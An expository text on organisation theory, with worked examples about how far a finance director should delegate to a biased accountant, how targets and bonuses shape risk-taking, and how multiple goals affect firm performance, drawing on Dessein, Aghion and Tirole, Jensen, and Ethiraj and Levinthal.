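Suppose the accountant takes pride in her work and likes to check the ledger more thoroughly than is worthwhile. The right amount of extra checking varies from month to month between 0 and 1 five-day weeks, with every amount equally likely. She knows the right amount and the finance director does not, but she always wants to spend one day, or 0.2 weeks, more. The company's loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error in weeks.

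If the director decides, the best guess is half a week every month, and the expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the accountant decides, she is wrong by 0.2 weeks every month, but the squared error is only 0.04, so the company does better to let her decide.

Letting her choose any amount up to four days, or 0.8, works better still. In the 60% of months when the right amount is below 0.6, she adds her usual day, which gives a squared error of 0.04. In the other months she would like to exceed the limit but has to stop at 0.8. The right amount in those months is between 0.6 and 1, so the limit is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the squared error averages only 0.0133. The average across all months is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.029.

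Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general rule that the best limit equals the amount the director would choose knowing only that the accountant has reached it. The limit of 0.8 satisfies this rule because the right amount averages 0.8 when the accountant reaches it. The table applies the rule to other preferences.

| Extra time the accountant wants | Director decides | Accountant decides | Best limit | Error with the best limit |
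|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 0.083 | 0.010 | 4½ days | 0.009 |
| 1 day | 0.083 | 0.040 | 4 days | 0.029 |
| 1½ days | 0.083 | 0.090 | 3½ days | 0.054 |
| 2½ days | 0.083 | 0.250 | 2½ days | 0.083 |

The limit works much like the accountant's closing date. It has little effect when she wants only slightly more time than the company does, and more effect as their preferences diverge. In the last row she always uses all the time allowed, so the director might as well set a fixed time.

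The director could instead ask the accountant how much checking is needed and then decide. But she can say anything without penalty and the director cannot verify it. Because she prefers an extra day of checking, she can credibly say only whether the right amount is above or below half a day. The expected error would be 0.061, which is worse than letting her decide freely. Wouter Dessein (2002) showed that a superior who cannot commit to acting on advice in a particular way often does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice, provided the two sides' preferences are fairly close. In this example, delegating is better than asking until the accountant wants almost a day and a half more checking than the company does.

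Two divisions whose products must fit together need to coordinate their decisions. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) found that leaving those decisions to the division managers can be better than centralising them, however important coordination is, if each manager cares enough about the other division. As coordination becomes more important, managers who talk directly to each other have more reason to be truthful, because each wants to match what the other does. Reporting to headquarters gives them more reason to exaggerate, because each wants headquarters to make the other division adapt.

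All these results concern one kind of decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked when someone should delegate every possible decision. They were writing about AI systems, but their theorem applies to any delegate. Delegating every decision requires nearly identical values, but delegating a limited set can make sense even when values differ considerably, if the delegate is better informed. The accountant's fondness for checking does little harm when she decides only how long to spend on the ledger, but it could do a great deal of harm if she also decided how many accountants to hire.

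### Formal and real authority

The accountant may have to put in effort to become better informed, and she will put in less if her superior is likely to overrule her. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the actual control over decisions. A director who signs whatever the accountant recommends because there is no time to study it has only formal authority.

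Suppose the company needs new accounting software. The director has a 50% chance of finding a suitable system. The accountant can find one with probability *e* if she puts in effort that lowers her payoff by *e*²/2. The director's favourite system is worth 1 to the director and 0.5 to the accountant, while the accountant's favourite is worth 1 to her and 0.8 to the director.

If the director keeps the final say, the accountant's search matters only in the half of cases where the director finds nothing, so she chooses *e* = 0.5. The director can then expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. If the accountant has the final say, she gets 1 when she finds her own favourite. When she doesn't, she has a 50% chance of getting the director's favourite, and that chance is worth 0.25 to her. She therefore chooses *e* = 0.75, and the director can expect 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. The director gains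 slightly from giving her the final say because she searches harder. If her favourite were worth only 0.6 to the director, the director would do better to keep the final say, with an expected 0.65 instead of 0.575.

A director can also gain by being busy. Suppose the director keeps the final say but has only a 20% chance of finding a system. The accountant knows that the director will probably have to accept her recommendation, so she raises *e* to 0.8. The director can then expect 0.712, compared with 0.70 for a director who has time to search.

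A superior can encourage effort by removing the easy option as well as by giving more freedom. In the monthly checking example, suppose the accountant now wants exactly what the company wants. To learn how much checking is right, she first has to look through the invoices, which is as unpleasant for her as a squared error of 0.1. If she can choose any amount of checking, she will skip the invoices and check for half a week every month, because her expected squared error is then only 0.083.

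Now suppose the director forbids anything between one and a half and three and a half days, perhaps by offering a choice between a quick check and a full review. If the accountant doesn't look through the invoices, her expected error rises to 0.123. If she does, it is 0.005, because in some months the ideal amount is one the director has ruled out. Looking now reduces her expected error by 0.118, which makes it worth the effort, so she does it. The company's expected error falls from 0.083 to 0.005.

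Dezső Szalay (2005) showed that a gap of this kind can be best even when both sides want the same thing. Ball and Gao extended the result to people with a bias. If the bias is small, the best rule combines an upper limit with a gap around the choice the person would make without gathering information. They also found that, depending on how much effort it takes to gather information, a superior may prefer someone with a slight bias to someone with none. Without gathering information, an accountant who likes to check for an extra day would spend three and a half days, while the director would want two and a half. The director can therefore forbid three and a half days and still allow two and a half.

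### Pass-or-fail targets and risk

A superior who can't tell what is achievable may set a target that is too hard or too easy, and either mistake can change the risks people take. Abbas and Matheson point out in *Utility* that someone rewarded only for meeting a target will maximise the chance of meeting it, whatever the average result.

Suppose a branch manager can choose a safe plan that will certainly earn £100,000, or a gamble that will earn £130,000 or £40,000 with equal probability, an average of £85,000. If his target is £110,000, he gambles, because the safe plan is sure to miss it. Now suppose the target is £90,000 and the alternative to the safe plan is a new product that will earn £200,000 or £80,000 with equal probability. The product averages £140,000, but he turns it down because the safe plan is sure to meet the target.

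Abbas and Matheson propose giving each plan its own target. The superior rates the plan on a scale from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, allowing for its risks. A plan rated 0.6 gets a target it has a 60% chance of beating. The plan that is best for the company then also gives the manager the best chance of beating the target. But they assume the superior and the manager agree on the odds. A branch manager who knows the odds better could understate his favourite plan's odds and get an easier target for it.

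Bonuses that rise with performance can have similar effects if they rise unevenly. In one of Jensen's examples, a manager earns $12,000 for meeting the budget exactly, $10,000 for reaching 80% of it and $20,000 for reaching 120%. If he meets the budget every year, he averages $12,000. If he can arrange to reach 80% one year and 120% the next, he averages $15,000, although the company has gained nothing. When there is a minimum for earning any bonus, managers who are sure to miss it lose no more pay by making the year's results even worse, and they can make the next year's bonus easier to earn by bringing forward future costs. Jensen watched the managers of one manufacturer try to reach their bonus by announcing in September that prices would rise 10% on 2 January, so that customers would order early. When it became clear in November that they would miss the bonus anyway, they announced the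 largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

Jensen's straight line would remove these incentives, but it is not always the best contract. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) analyses fund managers who choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. Under fairly general conditions, the best contract pays a fixed sum if the return exceeds a threshold. The manager earns no more for a return far above the threshold, so he has no reason to pursue one. To set the right threshold, the investor still needs some idea of the returns the manager could achieve.

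## How much of the overall goal subordinates should be given

A finance director can give the accountant only a date for closing the books. The director can also explain why the company needs them by then, or make the accountant responsible for other company goals, such as good relations with suppliers and low bank charges. Organisation theorists disagree about how much of this would help her.

### One purpose, several goals or a single score

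Chester Barnard argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an organisation needs a purpose its members accept. People at the top make general decisions and people lower down settle the details, so he wanted executives to keep teaching the general purpose to the lower levels. Otherwise the detailed decisions would not fit together. He wanted members to believe in the purpose more than to analyse it, and thought that understanding it intellectually could even divide them.

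Herbert Simon, who treated an organisation's goals as a set of constraints on its decisions, expected people to do better by attending to only some of them. Richard Cyert and James March developed this view in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, groups within a firm want different things, such as steady production, large stocks, high sales or profit, and never fully agree on how to rank them. As Ethiraj and Levinthal summarise it, firms cope by leaving decisions to the departments concerned, attending to conflicting goals one at a time, and using spare resources to compensate groups that lose out.

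In 2001 Michael Jensen, the critic of budget-based bonuses, argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless one always rises with the other. He predicted that managers with several goals would suffer "confusion and a lack of purpose". The garden-lamp company, for example, brings in 60*q* − *q*² pounds a day from selling *q* lamps and makes a profit of 60*q* − 2*q*². Up to 15 lamps, making more raises both revenue and profit. Between 15 and 30, each extra lamp raises revenue but lowers profit, so a manager told to maximise both would not know how many to make.

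Most large firms ignore Jensen's advice. Marshall Meyer, whom Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, reported in 2002 that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. Many use the *balanced scorecard*, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton designed to add measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the financial ones. A later version of Jensen's article, *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), objects that such a scorecard gives no overall score and may list two dozen measures without showing managers how much of one is worth giving up for another.

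Jensen proposed making long-run value the objective of the whole firm and giving each division a single score that fits the firm's strategy. He wrote that at lower levels this score "will generally not be value", so he would not have told the accountant to maximise the company's value either. His disagreement with Cyert and March was about whether somebody has to combine the goals into one figure.

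### A simulated firm with up to eight goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal tested Jensen's prediction with a computer simulation. They focused on decisions that affect several goals at once. In one of their examples, a customer could manage with a product on sale now, but a new one due in six months would suit her better. If the salesperson sells her the current one, sales rise now but she may be dissatisfied later. If he advises her to wait, she may go to a competitor.

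The simulated firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided equally among four departments. It has between one and eight goals, and every decision affects all of them. For each goal, the computer assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each setting of each decision. The firm's score on a goal is the average value of its 24 decisions, and its overall performance is its average score across all its goals.

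In each period, a randomly chosen department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal suffers. The rule is this cautious because Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that managers cannot weigh a gain on one goal against a loss on another. The researchers ran each simulation for 250 periods and averaged the results of 250 runs.

When the decisions did not affect one another, the firm reached a performance of about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals, it did not improve on its starting level of about 0.5.

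A short calculation reproduces these results. Reversing a decision is as likely to help a given goal as to harm it, so the chance that it helps all *G* goals is 1/2^*G*. When it does help, it raises the decision's contribution to each goal by 1/3 on average, the expected gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The firm should therefore end up at

0.5 + 1/(3 × 2^*G*),

which is 0.667 with one goal, 0.583 with two and 0.501 with eight. With eight goals, only one change in 256 is acceptable. The firm has 24 decisions, so in about 91% of cases it has no acceptable change to find, however long it searches.

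The same sort of calculation shows what the firm would achieve if its managers pursued only one of the goals, or if they could add the goals up and keep any change that raised the total.

| Number of goals | Keep a change only if no goal suffers | Pursue one goal and ignore the rest | Add the goals up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.582 |
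| 8 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

With four or more goals, managers who pursue only one do better than managers who try to respect them all, even when results are averaged across every goal. Changes made to advance one goal help the others about as often as they harm them, so the other goals stay at 0.5 on average while the chosen one rises to 0.667.

Managers who can combine the goals into a single total do best. Ethiraj and Levinthal concede that if people could do this, the problem would be trivial and many of their results would not hold. They cite much psychological evidence that people are bad at it. But the managers in their model are extremely cautious. A real accountant would probably accept one more complaint from a supplier in exchange for closing the books a week sooner, even if she could not put a price on either.

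Ethiraj and Levinthal also assume that one action commonly affects several goals. If so, Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another is hard to follow, because a single decision may do both measurable good and unmeasurable harm. As evidence, they cite correlations of −0.14 to −0.23 between measures such as return on assets and total return to shareholders, and argue that these could arise only if decisions affected more than one goal. But an outside event such as a rise in interest rates could also move two measures in opposite directions.

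### Different goals for different departments or years

Ethiraj and Levinthal then let decisions affect one another, through 90 links within departments and 30 between them. The firm did slightly better than before with one, two or four goals, because these links helped it move out of mediocre arrangements. With eight goals it still did not improve.

Giving the whole firm a single goal throughout, giving each department its own goals, and giving the whole firm one goal at a time all got the firm moving again. These approaches worked about equally well with four goals, but with eight it was best to give each department two of its own, because every goal then had somebody pursuing it. Departments sometimes harmed one another's goals, but the firm's average still rose.

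When the firm pursued its goals in turn, performance fell sharply at each switch, because managers gave up some of what they had achieved on the previous goal. With eight goals, they had only 32 periods for each, too few to make much progress. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of the Japanese equipment maker Komatsu, which changed its goal every few years. It concentrated on quality in the early 1960s to compete with Caterpillar, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expanding abroad. It returned to cutting costs in the late 1970s and set out to widen its product range in the early 1980s.

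The firm did best with one goal throughout when performance on its different goals tended to rise together. When the goals tended to conflict, pursuing only one harmed the others, and changing the goal periodically worked better. Giving departments separate goals worked less well when the departments had many links between them, as one would expect from Simon's idea of near-decomposability.

The managers in these comparisons differed in how they judged a change, as well as in how many goals they had. Those with all the goals judged it by its effect on the firm, while those with only some judged it by its effect on their own department. The table's figures suggest that this difference did not cause the main result. They are for departments with no links between them, where a change that helps one cannot harm another, and managers with a single goal still do better when there are four or more.

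### Why conflicting proposals can help

Cohen (1984), in *Conflict and Complexity*, used a computer model to show that an organisation may decide better when its units pursue conflicting subgoals than when they all judge alternatives by one organisational goal. He called this "search-enhancing conflict". As Ethiraj and Levinthal explain it, few alternatives satisfy everyone's requirements, so units that consider all those requirements propose similar alternatives. Units with narrower goals produce more varied proposals, which makes up for mistakes in choosing among them.

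Suppose head office asks two departments for ways to save money, and adopts the proposal that looks better. The true savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation *s*, and head office misjudges each proposal by an error with a standard deviation of £5,000. On average, the proposal it picks will then save

0.56*s*²/√(*s*² + 5,000²)

more than a typical one. If the departments all think alike and *s* is £2,000, choosing adds only about £400. If each pursues its own goal and *s* is £10,000, it adds about £5,000. The more varied proposals could therefore be worse by up to £4,600 on average and still leave the company better off.

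This works only if somebody compares the proposals by how well they serve the company's overall goal. If each department could carry out its own idea, the company would get an average proposal, and more variation among the proposals would not help.

### Several goals and a single profit figure

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation supports giving people an incomplete list of goals, but it does not show that a narrow objective is better than a profit figure they can use. Its managers face several goals that they cannot add together, whereas profit is a single figure. A firm that pursued only profit would count as having one goal in the model, the case in which firms do best. But that does not settle whether the accountant should pursue profit, because the simulated managers can see immediately whether a change has raised the score, while the accountant could not tell from annual profit whether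 a new routine for checking invoices had worked.

Psychologists' experiments on goal-setting are slightly more relevant. Ethiraj and Levinthal report that Locke and Latham's 1990 review found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague or easy ones. "Maximise profit" is a vague goal for an accountant. But a goal can also be too specific. Audia and colleagues (1996) gave people a task they could do in several ways, and found that setting goals for how they worked made their results worse.

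### What happens in firms with several goals

Obloj and Sengul (2020) studied French manufacturers. Sengul, in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, reports that firms tended to improve on a measure such as cost or market share when they made it an explicit goal, but became less likely to improve with each goal they added. When a firm pursued two goals together, such as efficiency and quality, its results on the two were more closely correlated than when it pursued them separately. Sengul suggests that having both goals helps firms discover changes that serve both.

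Ethiraj and Levinthal's cautious rule would produce the same pattern. Managers who reject any change that harms either goal make fewer changes, but the ones they keep improve performance on both. In the model, a quarter of possible changes qualify when there are two goals, compared with half when there is one. The French firms did not come to a standstill, though, so their managers were probably less cautious than the simulated ones, or had fewer conflicting goals.

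Extra goals hurt some firms more than others. Those with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay coped better, while those that relied on information technology to coordinate did worse. According to Sengul's research, companies that pursue both profit and a social purpose should keep the two together when one activity serves both, but specialised units work better when the two depend on separate activities that need different skills.

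This evidence has two limits. Firms choose their own goals, and a firm that is about to improve its quality may be more likely to announce quality as a goal. The goals were also for the firm as a whole, so the results do not show whether each manager had all of them or only a few.

Having several goals also makes it harder to learn from results. Suppose the accountant starts closing the books two days sooner but makes more errors. Levinthal and Rerup (2021) point out in *The Plural of Goal* that someone must interpret a mixed result like this before anyone can treat it as a success or a failure. People may choose the interpretation that makes them look good, or fight over it. The accountant can point to the closing date, and the factory manager to the errors in his repair costs. Levinthal and Rerup add that people may also embrace the ambiguity and learn from it, but an accountant with a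 single clear objective would not have to deal with it.

### When the measure replaces the goal

A narrow objective can make people forget what it is for. Suppose the director wants good relations with suppliers and measures them by the share of invoices paid within thirty days. The accountant may come to think that good relations consist of paying 98% of invoices on time, a mistake accounting researchers call *surrogation*. She then sees no reason to pay a struggling supplier early, even when the company could easily afford to. Unlike the insurance clerks who paid doubtful claims to protect their figures, she does not know that she is putting the measure ahead of the goal.

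Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation in experiments with participants acting as managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants paid on a single measure of a strategy were more likely to confuse the measure with the strategy than those paid on several measures. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), participants who had helped choose the strategy made this mistake less often. A company could therefore reduce surrogation by letting the accountant help decide what good relations with suppliers should mean, as well as by adding a measure such as the number of complaints.

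The paralysis that Ethiraj and Levinthal found arose because their firm's goals were unrelated. Adding measures need not cause it when the measures are signs of the same thing, as prompt payment and few complaints are. These usually improve together, so the accountant can improve one without harming the other. Measures of speed, accuracy and cost conflict more often, and giving her all of them would make her job harder.

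### Explaining the purpose of a task

Armies that practise *mission command* tell subordinates the purpose of a task and let them decide how to carry it out. The approach goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Under the US Army's doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), commanders describe the result they want and the reason for it, and expect subordinates to use their initiative when circumstances change. A written operation order also sets out the intentions of the commanders one and two levels above.

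For example, a captain might have orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a supply column can cross the river. If the enemy destroys the bridge at ten, a captain who knows only the task has nothing left to do, but one who knows about the column can look for a place for it to ford the river. That captain still does not have to work out what would do most to win the war.

The accountant could benefit in the same way. Suppose she has to close the books by the fifth working day because the bank reviews the company's loan on the eighth. One month the payroll file arrives late. If she knows only the deadline, she might meet it by using last month's payroll figures, or miss it by waiting for the file. If she also knows about the review, she can send the bank provisional figures, clearly marked, and finish the ledger two days later. She needs to know who will use her work next and when, which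 the director can tell her in a sentence, but she doesn't need to estimate how the loan will affect long-run profit.

Doctrine describes how an army wants its officers to behave. It is not evidence that they do so, or that they win more battles as a result. Mission command also depends on long training and on trust between ranks. An accountant who knows that the company needs the loan has a reason to make the figures look better, and WorldCom's finance chief appealed to the company's survival to persuade his staff to keep making false entries. The director should explain the purpose to the accountant so that she can choose better among honest ways of doing the work, while making clear that the purpose never justifies a false figure.

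### Judging the work as a whole

The director can also leave the wider goal out of the accountant's instructions but use it when assessing her. At the end of the year, the director might base her bonus on a judgement of her work as a whole, taking into account things that no formula covers, such as a trick that closed the books faster without benefiting the company.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed bonuses that depend on the employer's judgement in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). A court can enforce a bonus based on a closing date, but it cannot establish whether the accountant did good work overall, so the director could save money after a good year by claiming to be disappointed. The accountant will trust the promise of a bonus only if the director has more to lose from breaking it than from paying.

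In the earlier example of the accountant who divides her effort between speed and catching errors, her work was at best worth 25 to the company (9 from speed and 16 from catching errors) and cost her 12.5 in effort, leaving a surplus of 12.5. Suppose the director promises her a bonus equal to what her work is worth, and she accepts a salary 12.5 below what she could get elsewhere, so the company keeps the surplus. If the director breaks the promise, the company saves 25 once, but the accountant stops believing in the bonus and makes no extra effort, so the company loses 12.5 every year afterwards. At an interest rate *r*, that loss is worth 12.5/*r* today, so keeping the promise is worthwhile as long as *r* is below 50%. The rate can also stand for the chance that the director or the accountant will soon leave, which makes future losses matter less.

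Suppose the company could fall back on a formula that rewards speed alone and earns a surplus of 4.5. If trust broke down, the company would lose only 8 a year, so the promise would be believable only if *r* were below 32%. With a formula that counts speed and errors equally, it would lose 0.25 a year, and *r* would have to be below 1%. The better the formula, the less the director has to fear from breaking a promise. Baker and colleagues proved that a good enough formula can make discretionary bonuses impossible, even when they would have led to the best result.

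In the example, the director can avoid this problem by using both a formula and a discretionary bonus. The speed formula pays the accountant 9, and the director promises the other 16 for catching errors. Breaking that promise saves only 16 and still costs 8 a year, so the promise is again believable up to an interest rate of 50%. Baker and colleagues likewise found cases in which a formula and a discretionary bonus are worthwhile only together.

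The model assumes that the director judges the accountant's work correctly. In practice the director sees only part of it and may favour people who are pleasant or agree with the director. An accountant whose bonus depends on the director's opinion also has a reason to produce the figures the director wants. An auditor would be a safer judge of the work that banks and tax officials rely on, because an auditor does not benefit from a higher profit figure.
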